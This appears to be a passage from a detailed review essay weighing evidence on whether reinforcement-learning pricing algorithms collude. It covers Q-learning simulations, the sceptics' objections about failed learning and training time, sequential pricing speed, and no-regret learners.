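The last two rows of the table fit the collusion view less well. When a third seller came and went at random, or when the programs remembered two periods instead of one, profits stayed well above the competitive level, but a forced price cut was profitable more often than not. By Calvano and colleagues' own definition, much of that extra profit isn't collusion. They attribute this to the programs' larger tables and, with entry and exit, to the added uncertainty, and say that more exploration recovers some of the lost profit when memory is longer. They may be right, but in at least these two versions of the market, prices stayed high even though the punishments that are supposed to explain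 them usually failed to make a price cut unprofitable.

### How two programs could coordinate without talking

The simulations also suggest that shared history can take the place of an agreement, which would answer Kühn and Tadelis's objection that algorithms don't make coordination any easier. When Calvano and colleagues gave new partners to programs that had already settled, the profit gain fell at first from 85% to about 20%, because what each program had learned was useful almost only against its original partner. Even with random exploration switched off, the new pairs returned to a profit gain only somewhat below the old one, in less than a tenth of the original time.

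Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that collusion can arise in a much simpler setting. Two players each either cooperate, which corresponds to a high price, or defect, which corresponds to a low one. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learners remember one round and begin by always defecting.

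Repeated mutual defection lowers the players' estimate for defecting again until it falls below their estimate for cooperating, and both switch. After a round of mutual cooperation, their table still has a higher estimate for defecting, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Each defection from mutual cooperation leads back to the poor payoff of mutual defection, so the estimate for defecting after cooperation keeps falling. Eventually it drops below the estimate for continuing to cooperate, and from then on both cooperate.

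They end up with a strategy known as Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, in which each player cooperates if both did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. After one player defects alone, both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating. This is a simpler version of the price war in the pricing simulations, where the seller that made the cut also lowers its price along with its rival.

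The proof covers only self-play, in which a single table determines both players' choices, so both strategies change together when the table changes. Two separate firms wouldn't have that advantage. The proof also requires the starting estimates for cooperating to be high enough, and Calvano (a co-author of both papers) and colleagues blame inflated starting estimates for spurious collusion. The collusion in the proof differs because the learners have memory and Pavlov is a true equilibrium, in which neither player gains by defecting. In the pricing simulations, changing the starting estimates changed the size of the profit gain but didn't eliminate it. The gain was 98% with inflated estimates and no random exploration, and 73% when the starting estimates were based on the rival always charging the competitive price.

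### Sellers who take turns

In all of these simulations, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein thought this unrealistic, since two firms' programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same time, so he had his sellers take turns. Each price stays fixed for two periods, and the rival sets its own price in between. The products are identical and cost nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller takes every customer. In his main version there are seven possible prices from 0 to 1, and joint profit is highest when both sellers charge 0.5.

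A seller who moves second can see its rival's current price, so its program needs no record of earlier prices. Its table has only 7 × 7 = 49 cells.

Klein ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them the programs reached what he calls a collusive equilibrium, with profits above the competitive level and neither seller able to gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of those, both sellers charged 0.5, the price that maximises joint profit. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in these 241 sessions. Prices spiralled downward, which cost the undercutting seller more than it had gained, and returned to 0.5 after a few periods. The recovery looks gradual when averaged across sessions, but in each session it came from one seller abruptly raising its price.

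He used a demanding benchmark for competition. When sellers take turns setting prices and care about the future, pricing at cost isn't a stable outcome even without collusion, so he compared profits with those from the most competitive stable pattern, in which each seller earns about 0.061 per period. If the sellers maximized their joint profit, each would earn 0.125.

When the number of possible prices rose to 25, almost no session ended in equilibrium. Most fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until the price is low, then one of them raises its price sharply and the cycle repeats. Repricers with an undercutting rule produce the same pattern when their software resets to the maximum price. Average profits stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark. But within a session, the same seller always made the costly price increase, while the other waited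 for it and earned about as much as under full collusion, or more. The seller that kept raising its price could have earned more with a different strategy but never found it. By the standard Klein applies to his other sessions, these prices are therefore above the competitive level but not a collusive equilibrium.

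## The case that the simulated collusion is a failure to learn

Den Boer and colleagues deny that Q-learners reach their high prices by learning to collude. They argue that many pairs stop learning before either program has found its best strategy, and that the pairs that do collude take so long that no firm would profit. They first made this case in a 2022 working paper. In the version they published in *Management Science* in June 2026, they conclude that competition authorities don't yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out an agreement or design them to collude.

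### A market with only two prices

With 15 possible prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to check. Den Boer and colleagues allowed only the competitive price and the monopoly price, and kept the rest of the market the same. As before, each seller earns 0.223 if both charge the competitive price and 0.338 if both charge the monopoly price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

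A strategy now only has to specify a price for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. That makes 16 strategies and 256 pairs, few enough to check one by one. Only three pairs are equilibria, and in each of them both sellers use the same strategy: always charging the low price, grim trigger, or Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift). Always charging the low price is not collusion. The other two strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme. But if one seller randomly picks the low price once, grim trigger keeps both sellers at the low price, while Pavlov returns them to the high price.

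In 1,000 simulated sessions, 41% of pairs ended up playing Pavlov, 2.4% grim trigger, and 3.6% the low price. The other 53% settled on strategies that weren't an equilibrium. Yet by the end both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time. The Pavlov and grim trigger pairs can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so a large share of the high prices came from pairs in which at least one program had failed to find its best strategy.

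This is good evidence that failed learning can keep prices high, but weaker evidence against collusion. When den Boer and colleagues say the programs don't "systematically" learn to collude, they mean that it doesn't happen every time. Software that colluded in 43% of markets would still be a serious problem for any competition authority. Their test for an equilibrium is also strict. Each program must respond optimally to all four outcomes, including any that never occur once prices have settled, so some of the 53% might pass the looser test Calvano and colleagues mainly used. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in another simplified market also learned Pavlov.

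### What a price war proves

Calvano and colleagues inferred collusion from the price war that followed a forced price cut. Den Boer and colleagues object that most of the published figures are averages, which could hide sessions with a very different pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have largely answered this objection with a pair-by-pair count.

Their other objection is a counterexample. Suppose both sellers charge the high price except in the round after seller A alone has charged the low price, when both charge the low price. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price for one round, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and the high price in the round after. A earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.338 in each round, so the result looks exactly like a punishment. But if seller B cuts its price, A keeps charging the high price. B could therefore earn 0.368 a round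 instead of 0.338 by always charging the low price, so the pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium.

The counterexample is sound, but forcing B to make the cut would expose it. The experimenter is as likely to pick B as A, so roughly half of the forced cuts in lopsided pairs like this should have been profitable. About 94% of forced cuts in the 15-price sessions lost money, so such pairs can hardly make up more than an eighth of those sessions. The size of the missed profit also suggests that such pairs are uncommon. At a shared price of 1.78, a seller whose rival never reacted could earn about 10% more by moving to 1.62 and staying there, yet the programs fell short of their best response by only 0.2% on average.

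Den Boer and colleagues reply that a small shortfall shows only that a pair is close to some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. That is true, but when prices are also high, a seller can be close to its best response only if something makes undercutting unprofitable. The counterexample therefore explains little of the evidence from the 15-price market.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also followed when a seller raised its price, which is harder to reconcile with collusion. A seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so a human colluder would welcome the increase or take it as an invitation to raise its own price. Some of the programs settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised any move away from them. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning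 Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, give this as one reason for thinking that nobody has settled how to identify collusion between learning programs.

The original simulations contain signs of the same behaviour. In the one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, the programs moved towards low prices and then climbed back from every pair of prices except the usual one. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points. The price war therefore looks like a general reaction to unfamiliar prices. That would also explain why a tiny price cut sets off as large a drop as a big cut does, a pattern that Calvano and colleagues thought only punishment could explain.

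A general reaction of this kind still deters undercutting by making it unprofitable, and Epivent and Lambin accept that it can be part of an equilibrium. But the stronger claim, that the programs have learned to recognise cheating and punish it, does not hold.

*Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (Dorner, 2021) suggests another way to tell punishment from ordinary competition: check whether the punisher gives up any profit. On that test, the simulated price wars look fairly ordinary. When A cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62, B responds with about 1.54 on average, almost exactly its most profitable response to 1.62. A charges about 1.56 in the round when B responds, and B's most profitable price against 1.56 would be about 1.51. B therefore gives up no profit that a purely competitive seller would have kept.

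But grim trigger doesn't require any sacrifice within a round either, since charging the competitive price is each seller's best reply when the other does the same. Dorner allows that punishments requiring no such sacrifice can sometimes support collusion, and in that case would look for sellers who pass up an obvious short-term gain. The trained programs at 1.78 do pass up such a gain, since a price cut would raise that round's profit by 10%.

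### Why collusion takes so long to learn

Neither collusive strategy is an equilibrium while the programs are exploring heavily. If a rival picks most of its prices at random, its next price hardly depends on what a seller did last round, so the seller gains nothing by not undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.95, den Boer and colleagues calculate that grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once the probability of a random pick falls below 51.5%, and Pavlov once it falls below 29.2%. At the rate they chose for reducing exploration, the programs reach those thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. Pavlov pairs were almost absent from the simulations before period 12,308, and then became more common until about period 40,000.

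After that point, learning to collude still depends on coincidences. By then most programs charge the high price only when they pick it at random, and the chance that both sellers do so in the same round is 2.1% at period 12,308 and 0.008% at period 40,000. One such round isn't enough, because a program's estimate for charging the high price again goes up if the rival also stays high but goes down if the rival cuts. Both programs also have to switch at about the same time, since a program that switches to the high price alone earns 0.118 and soon switches back. These coincidences become too rare as exploration fades, so pairs that haven't reached Pavlov by then probably never will.

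If exploration fades sooner, the starting point comes earlier, but there are fewer chances for the coincidences to happen. The table converts the starting points that den Boer and colleagues report into calendar time and gives the share of sessions that ended in a collusive equilibrium.

| Speed at which exploration fades (β) | Periods before Pavlov is possible | With hourly price changes | With price changes every minute | Sessions ending in collusion |
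|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 140 years | 2.3 years | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 14 years | 85 days | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 17 months | 9 days | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 51 days | 21 hours | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 5 days | 2 hours | 1% |

Two other changes to the program didn't help. Starting exploration at 29.2%, so that Pavlov is possible from the first period, left learning slow and reduced the share of Pavlov pairs from 41% to about 36%. A constant exploration rate of 10% could reduce collusion substantially. Still, the table gives more reason to worry about collusion than the sceptics' summary of it suggests. In the middle row, if prices change every minute, collusion becomes possible after nine days, and most of the programs that learn it do so within a month.

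### Ninety-seven years of hourly prices

With 15 prices, the algorithms take longer to converge. Calvano and colleagues report an average of 850,000 periods near the middle of their parameter grid, which is about 97 years if prices change every hour, or 1.6 years if they change every minute.

Discounting makes the problem worse. At a discount factor of 0.95, den Boer and colleagues calculate that all profits after period 165 add less than 0.1% to a firm's total discounted profit. If prices are set hourly, 165 periods last about a week, and if they are set every minute, under three hours. By period 850,000, the weight on a unit of profit is a decimal with almost 19,000 zeros after the point.

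The programs learn practically nothing in those first 165 periods. On average, they choose prices at random in more than 164 of them, even when random choice fades at the fastest rate in the original grid. Random pricing pays well in this market, with a profit gain of about 0.50, but only because most of the 15 allowed prices are above the competitive price. With a list of prices that starts just above cost and centres on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22% less than competing would. The headline profit gain of 85% measures profit only after the programs have settled, so it doesn't mean that a firm would have gained by installing the program.

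This objection rests partly on the discount factor of 0.95. With hourly prices, a firm with that discount factor would value tomorrow's profit at 29% of today's, and no real firm is that impatient. Den Boer and colleagues themselves give 0.9999 as a reasonable figure for daily prices, equivalent to annual interest of 3.7%. A firm that discounts at this rate cares about profits several years away.

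But as the discount factor approaches 1 and future profits count for more, the share of two-price sessions in which Q-learners reach a collusive equilibrium falls to zero, even when the programs explore for longer. The likely reason is that long-run values become very large, and exploration fades before the programs' estimates reach them. Calvano and colleagues also note that the profit gain starts to fall when the discount factor is very close to 1, and call this a known failure of Q-learning. The objection about time therefore still holds after the correction, at least for plain Q-learning.

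The first of Calvano and colleagues' two replies is that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, even after allowing for the effect of random pricing. That shortens the wait for higher profits, but not to 165 periods, because by then the programs have set almost all their prices at random.

Their second reply is that firms would train their programs in a simulation first, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time. Den Boer and colleagues answer that a program needs real customers to learn what they will pay. This seems too strong, since most firms can estimate demand from their sales records. The bigger difficulty is that a firm doesn't have its rival's program to train against. Programs trained with one partner adapted to a new one fairly quickly, but still took more than 165 periods. Klein, whose own Q-learners colluded, rejects the charge that autonomous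 collusion is science fiction. But in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) names practical application as the main limitation of programs that learn this way.

### Starting together with the same software

In the main simulations, both sellers install the same algorithm at the same time, with the same learning rate, exploration schedule, list of prices and starting estimates. Den Boer and colleagues say this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. If so, the collusion is hardly autonomous, and existing law already covers it.

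The starting estimates and the price list both require knowledge of demand that the programs supposedly lack. Calvano and colleagues filled the starting table with the profits each price would earn against a rival pricing at random, and built the price list around the competitive and monopoly prices. Real sellers would also lose profit on every bad price they tried, but *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that the simulated learners can explore as much as they like because only the final outcome counts. It describes their exploration as a kind of costless "pre-game".

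Some of these assumptions matter less than others. Den Boer and colleagues themselves expect similar results if the firms choose somewhat different learning rates and exploration speeds. The profit gain also persisted with different starting estimates, and Calvano and colleagues found that it stayed above 60% when they extended the price list down to just below cost. Two sellers could also end up with the same algorithm and default settings without any agreement, by subscribing to the same product.

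The simulations' assumption that both programs start together is harder to defend. Collusion becomes possible only when both programs are exploring little, and it takes hold only if both then change their behaviour at about the same time. A program that starts a year after its rival has to learn against an opponent that has already stopped exploring and barely changes its behaviour. It might still learn to collude, but the original simulations don't show that it would. Calvano and colleagues list the diversity of competing algorithms among the open questions.

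### A simple rule that beats Q-learning

Firms choose their software as well as their prices. Den Boer and colleagues therefore argue that, even when two Q-learners are in equilibrium with each other, there is no reason to expect both firms to keep using them if either could earn more with a different algorithm.

To test this, they used Exp3, a well-known learning rule that ignores the rival's past prices. It estimates how much each price would have earned so far and picks the better ones more often. Exp3 is a no-regret algorithm, which means that in the long run it does at least as well as the best single fixed price would have done, whatever the rival does. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each had a profit gain of 0.49, measured this time on total discounted profit, including the learning period. A firm that switched to Exp3 raised its own profit gain to 0.62 and cut its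 rival's to 0.26. If the rival then switched too, both ended up at 0.37. Each firm does better with Exp3 whatever the other uses, but both do worse when both use it, so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma.

In this comparison, Exp3 beats Q-learners that have barely begun to use what they have learned, so the result is limited evidence against trained programs. The test covers about 84,500 periods, and at its exploration speed a Q-learner still picks more than 70% of its prices at random at the end. The 0.49 that two Q-learners earn is the same as random pricing earns. Calvano and colleagues' claim that a clever opponent has very little scope to exploit their programs applies only to programs that have finished learning, and they leave the learning phase as an open question.

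Den Boer and colleagues also suggest that a rival could exploit a trained Pavlov player by mixing in periods of low prices. This doesn't seem to work with the payoffs they use. A seller who always charges the low price against Pavlov averages about 0.295 a round, less than the 0.338 it would earn by cooperating.

Both sides can therefore be right about what they tested. But a firm that installs the algorithm must go through the learning phase first, which may last years, so this is one of the sceptics' better points. A sensible firm would probably not choose this form of Q-learning, and Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

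### Whether more exploration would restore competition

Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that seemingly collusive behaviour could come from imperfect exploration and need not require great sophistication. They simulated a few independent learning programs that buy and sell a storable good, using battery operators as their example. The programs had access only to past market prices and their own payoffs, and they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, 2024) likewise suggests that more sophisticated learning may reduce seeming collusion.

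Longer exploration mostly raises prices in the pricing simulations, whereas it should lower them if too little exploration were the main cause of high prices. In the two-price market, the share of sessions that end in a collusive equilibrium rises from 1% when exploration fades fastest to 55% when it fades slowest. In the 15-price market, the profit gain also tends to be highest where exploration is extensive and the learning rate is low, though Calvano and colleagues found that too much exploration or too low a learning rate eventually reduces it. Imperfect exploration therefore explains these results poorly, though it may explain the battery market.

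*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that never stop exploring show no collusion if their exploration rate is high enough. Theory predicts this in the two-price market for any constant rate above 51.5%, because neither collusive strategy is then an equilibrium. The programs in that case fail to collude because their rival's behaviour is too random, not because they have learned any better.

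Firms may not choose the exploration rate best for customers, either. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) studies firms that each set their own Q-learner's exploration level before play starts. In every equilibrium, both firms earned more than the competitive profit. In simulations, they tended to explore more than would maximise their joint profit, but not enough to eliminate the extra profit. Conjeaud calls these outcomes collusive because of the profits, without requiring a reward-punishment scheme. The paper also counts only long-run average profits, so the time objection applies here too.

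### What would convince the sceptics

Dorner objects more generally that simulated markets are simple enough for simple algorithms to handle, and so avoid many of the problems that machine learning faces in real markets. Dorner therefore thought it was too early to change competition law to deal with self-learning programs. This judgement is more dated than the others, because it depends on what learning algorithms could do in 2021, and Dorner saw no fundamental barrier to their learning to cooperate later.

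Den Boer and colleagues set five conditions for a convincing demonstration of algorithmic collusion. Demand should vary at random, and the firms should not know how it depends on prices. The firms should not have to start at the same time. Researchers should measure the profit that firms are trying to maximise, which for a long-lived firm accounts for the cost of learning. Finally, the algorithm should do well against reasonable competitive rivals as well as copies of itself.

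They think an algorithm could meet these conditions, and cite two projects by members of their own team as evidence that one can be built. Such an algorithm would probably need one part that looks for a collusive price, another that competes, and a third that chooses between them based on the rival's behaviour. They advise competition authorities to develop the expertise to find that structure in firms' code.

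## The case that prices rise without any collusion

Researchers on both sides of the argument over Q-learning look for punishment, either to show that it keeps prices high or to show that it often doesn't. A third group thinks punishment matters less than either side assumes. Shoppers pay the same high price whatever keeps it up, and pricing algorithms can raise prices in several ways without any seller punishing another. In some of these cases, a seller is making a mistake that better software would correct. In others, each seller is doing the best it can given what the other does, so neither would gain by cutting its price.

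### When one seller always prices second

The simplest cause is a difference in speed. Take a market that is easy to solve by hand, with two sellers who have no costs. Each of them sells

quantity = 1 − own price + ½ × rival's price

If both sellers set their prices at the same time, each does best by charging 0.5 plus a quarter of the price it expects from the other. That leads both to the competitive price of 0.667.

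Now suppose seller B has a program that watches A's price and always resets B's own price to the most profitable response, while A can change its price only once a week. A knows that if it charges pA, B will soon charge 0.5 + 0.25 × pA. Once B has reacted, A's sales are therefore

1 − pA + ½ × (0.5 + 0.25 × pA) = 1.25 − 0.875 × pA

and A's profit is highest at pA = 1.25 / (2 × 0.875) = 0.714.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
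|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| B always reacts to A | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Both maximise joint profit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

B undercuts A by 5%, makes no threats, and always charges whatever is best for itself. But A has less reason to compete. If B's price were stuck at 0.679, A could raise its profit from 0.446 to 0.448 by cutting its price to 0.670. Because B's program would respond by dropping its price to 0.667, A's profit would instead fall to 0.445.

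Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, prove that when one seller updates its prices faster than the other, both charge more than the competitive price, provided the products are substitutes and each seller's best price rises with its rival's. The faster seller charges less and earns more than the slower one. Economists had long known that prices rise when one firm moves first, but most dismissed the idea as unrealistic because it was hard to see what would keep firms moving in that order. Brown and MacKay argue that software does, since a firm whose software updates prices weekly can't easily change them between updates.

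Cruder rules can have the same effect. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival has little reason to cut its price, because it would still be the more expensive of the two and wouldn't win over bargain hunters.

The slower seller may not want to catch up. In Brown and MacKay's own example, where the products compete more closely, a seller would pay up to 21% of its profit for software twice as fast as its rival's. If both had the fast software, one of them would pay up to 8% of its profit to return to the slower software, because prices are competitive when both sellers have the same speed.

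The effect of speed on prices depends on the market. In the example above, prices rise by only 7% and 2%. In the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.473, the same calculation gives prices of about 1.64 and 1.54 and an average profit gain of about 0.37. This gain requires no learning or memory, though it is well short of the 0.85 that their trained Q-learners reached.

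### When both sellers' rules react

Prices can go higher still if each seller commits to a rule that follows the other's price. In the same hand-solved market, suppose each seller charges 0.40 plus half the rival's price. Both prices settle at 0.80, which is 20% above the competitive price, and each seller earns 0.48. Neither can do better by changing its own rule. If B's price stayed at 0.80, A's best price would be 0.70. But if A charged 0.70, B would follow its rule and charge 0.75, and A would earn about 0.47 instead of 0.48.

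Brown and MacKay show that straight-line rules like these can support almost any pair of prices, including fully collusive ones in their example. The theory's weakness is that it therefore doesn't predict which prices sellers will reach. Brown and MacKay expect high prices because sellers' rules usually move their prices in the same direction as the rival's. In their simulations, sellers adjusted such rules at random and kept the changes that raised profit, and prices mostly ended up above the competitive level.

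B's drop to 0.75 deters undercutting, as a punishment would, but B's price depends only on A's current price and returns to 0.80 as soon as A's does. The drop is also smaller than under ordinary competition, where B would respond to 0.70 with its most profitable price, 0.675. Brown and MacKay deliberately excluded rules with a sudden drop in price, which would look collusive to any regulator. Even so, following a rival's price is hard to distinguish here from punishing a cut.

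### Allergy pills at five retailers

To find out whether real sellers differ in how quickly they change prices, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They don't reveal which retailer is which. Two of the five could change a price within the hour, and one updated once a day. The other two updated once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

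The fast retailers appeared to be watching the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. Slower retailers also charged more. The same product cost about 7% more at the second-fastest retailer than at the fastest, 10% more at the daily one, and 28% and 33% more at the two weekly ones.

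The prices fall in the order the theory predicts, but the gaps look too large for speed to be the only cause. Speed alone produces a gap of 5% in the hand-solved market and at most 20% in Brown and MacKay's example. They found that shipping and distribution costs weren't the main explanation, though they accept that the retailers may attract different customers. Shoppers who order from a pharmacy chain, for example, may care less about price.

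Brown and MacKay also fitted a model of the market to these data. It implies that average prices were 5% higher, and profits 10% higher, than if all five retailers had set their prices simultaneously. Because this comparison is with a hypothetical market, the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that speed explains the retailers' behaviour.

### Learning only from the price charged

None of this requires the software to learn. When it does learn, how it uses the information from each sale can matter as much as whether it can punish. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two sellers of identical products that cost 2 to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10, and the competitive price is about 2.1. The programs choose among 100 prices, with no memory and no weight on future profits, so they can't run a reward-punishment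 scheme.

In one version, each program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. In the other, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and updates all 100 estimates. The programs that updated every estimate settled at 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 periods. Those that updated one estimate at a time took thousands of periods and ended at a median price of 8.34. The lowest price any of them reached was 5.06.

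Suppose both programs charge 8.34. They split the market, and each earns (8.34 − 2) / 2 = 3.17. Either could take the whole market and earn 6.24 by cutting its price one step to 8.24. But its profit estimate for 8.24 comes from earlier periods, when the rival often charged less. All estimates start between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn, and each period without a sale lowers the estimate for the price charged by 10%. An estimate of 15 falls to 3.09 after fifteen such periods. Once every other estimate is below 3.17, both programs keep charging 8.34. Neither tries 8.24 again, so the estimates for that price stay too low.

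Calvano and colleagues would call this spurious collusion. Random exploration reduces it but doesn't always eliminate it. When Asker and colleagues had the programs try random prices during the first 10,000 periods, the median final price was still 4.15 at the highest rate of exploration they tested. Exploration nearly eliminated spurious collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, so it may just need more time to work.

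Final prices fell further, to between 2.03 and 3.84, when Asker and colleagues gave the programs only the rule that raising a price never increases sales and lowering it never reduces them. This seems closer to how real software would work. As they point out, even a shopkeeper can infer something about other prices from sales at today's price. Adding sellers also reduced the share of runs that ended above the competitive price, which was 72% with three sellers, 12% with five and 0.1% with ten.

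Updating every estimate doesn't guarantee low prices either. When Asker and colleagues gave the programs a memory of the last period's prices and a discount factor of 0.95, those that updated every estimate settled at a median price of 6.25, and the others at 10. A program can't observe how its rival would have reacted in the next period to a price it didn't charge, even though it can calculate what that price would have earned in the current period.

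In the same simulations, programs that updated one estimate at a time charged an average of 8.33 without memory or concern for the future, and 9.83 with both. The competitive price was at most about 2.5, so roughly 80% of the increase occurred even when punishment was impossible. In Calvano and colleagues' market, by contrast, programs without memory kept only a small part of the extra profit. The share that needs no punishment evidently depends on the market and on how the programs explore, so we can't infer much about real sellers from either result.

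### Experiments that coincide

A program that does test other prices can still misestimate demand if its rival is testing at the same time. In the hand-solved market, A sells 0.10 more if it cuts its price by 0.10 and B's stays the same. If B also cuts by 0.10, A sells only 0.05 more. A program that ignores B's price will therefore underestimate how much shoppers respond to its own price cuts, and will charge more as a result.

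Suppose that whenever one seller's price moves by 1, the other's moves by k on average. The price at which neither program sees any reason to change is then

price = 1 / (1.5 − 0.5 × k)

If the two sellers' experiments are unrelated, k is 0 and the price is 0.667, the competitive level. If they match perfectly, k is 1 and the price is 1, the monopoly level. At k = 0.5 the price is 0.80, the same price at which the two reacting rules settled. Under those rules, too, each seller's price moved half as much as its rival's. A program that tracks only its own profit can't distinguish a rival's reaction from a coincidence.

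*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that Hansen, Misra and Pai found correlated experiments of this kind with a learning method called upper confidence bound (UCB). UCB takes each price's average profit so far, adds a bonus if the price has rarely been tried, and picks the price with the highest total. It makes no random choices, so two copies that get similar results tend to try the same prices at the same time. The effect occurs only when profits contain fairly little random noise. In the later paper's own experiments, UCB produced high prices only when all sellers ran the same version, and much less often with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the competitive level.

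Banchio and Mantegazza describe a related effect that doesn't depend on identical experiments. As *Learning to Charge More* summarises it, when two programs seldom explore, they make persistent errors in their estimates. These errors become correlated, and the programs keep returning to high prices together.

The market with only two prices shows how this could happen. Both programs charge the high price and earn 0.338, until A tries the low price, earns 0.368 and stays there. B now earns only 0.118, so its estimate for the high price falls below its estimate for the low price, and it switches too. Both then earn 0.223, and their estimates for the low price fall together, while their estimates for the high price stay the same because neither is charging it. Eventually, perhaps after some false starts, both programs' estimates for the low price fall below those for the high price at about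 the same time. Both go back to the high price and earn 0.338 again, until one of them experiments.

This depends on each program updating only its estimate for the price it charges. A program that updated both estimates would record higher earnings for the low price in every round, whatever its rival did.

### Prices that stick when experimenting stops

A price can also last because it was in use when the programs stopped experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* proves that this can happen to Q-learners that remember one period. Every estimate of a price's value starts at zero, and the programs choose prices at random, favoring those with higher estimates. In one possible run, every seller happens to charge the same high price the whole time the programs are experimenting. That price earns a profit, so its estimate rises while the estimates for untried prices stay at zero. When experimenting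 ends, each program picks the price with the highest estimate and keeps it. No seller has tried undercutting, so none has learned that it would be more profitable.

The paper gives a minimum probability for this outcome, which is above zero but may be small. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance that both pick a particular price in the first period is 1 in 225, and the run requires the same coincidence in every later period. The minimum must therefore shrink quickly as the experimental phase gets longer. Randomly drawn starting estimates can also cause lock-in, sometimes well before experimenting ends.

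The proof assumes only that the price is profitable, so the competitive price can lock in just as a high one can. Which price locks in depends on what the programs happened to try. The theorem therefore explains why a high price might persist, but not why we should expect one. Rothschild had already shown in 1974 that even a single seller who experiments optimally may settle on a price that isn't the most profitable.

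### A no-regret learner and a rival that ignores it

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a market can have high prices even when sellers make no threats and miss no easy profits. Economists have usually held that prices stay high only because of threats or because sellers make mistakes, such as never discovering the benefit of undercutting.

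One of the two sellers uses a no-regret algorithm such as Exp3. Its regret is the profit it missed by not always charging the best fixed price, and this becomes negligible per round in the long run. No-swap-regret algorithms meet a stricter standard. In the long run, they would also have gained a negligible amount per round by replacing any one price with another every time they used it, such as charging 0.70 whenever they charged 0.80. Earlier work found that average prices become competitive if both sellers meet this stricter standard, which made such algorithms look safe.

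In the main version of the model, the products are identical and cost nothing to supply. Total demand is fixed at 1 for any price up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets all of it. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to zero. The theorem has two conditions:

- One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm.
- The other seller earns at least as much as it would by picking its price at random each round, with every allowed price equally likely.

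Both sellers then earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit, and the average price stays at a fixed share of the monopoly price. These shares don't shrink towards zero as the steps between allowed prices get smaller, although the competitive price does.

To see why, suppose the other seller picks its price at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. These earnings are highest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret learner has to charge about 0.5 in nearly every round, and it earns 0.25 on average. The random seller is cheaper half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 on average. Customers therefore pay an average of 0.375, although the product costs nothing to supply.

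The learner responds to high prices by charging fairly high prices itself, as any sensible competitor would. This lets the other seller profit without reacting to the learner's prices. If the other seller earns a good profit, it must be charging fairly high prices fairly often. The learner could then have earned a decent profit by charging one fixed price, so its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns a decent profit too.

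The proof guarantees only small shares of the monopoly profit, about 1% for the seller that prices at random. But that seller can earn more by charging close to 1 about 37% of the time and spreading its other prices so that the learner earns the same 0.37 at any price from 0.37 up to nearly 1. A tiny adjustment to the odds then makes the top of that range the learner's best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues confirmed this figure numerically for up to 200 allowed prices, but have not proved it in general.

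If the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, this arrangement is also an equilibrium, because in the long run neither seller could gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats. One seller ignores its rival completely, so it can't punish, and the learner only maximises its own profit. The seller that ignores its rival profits from letting the other adapt, like the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's theory.

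The result requires two different kinds of seller. When both use common no-regret methods, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this market become competitive. Their upper bound on the time this takes is enormous, even with only 20 allowed prices, but simulations by Asker and colleagues suggest that learners that update every estimate can reach competitive prices quickly.

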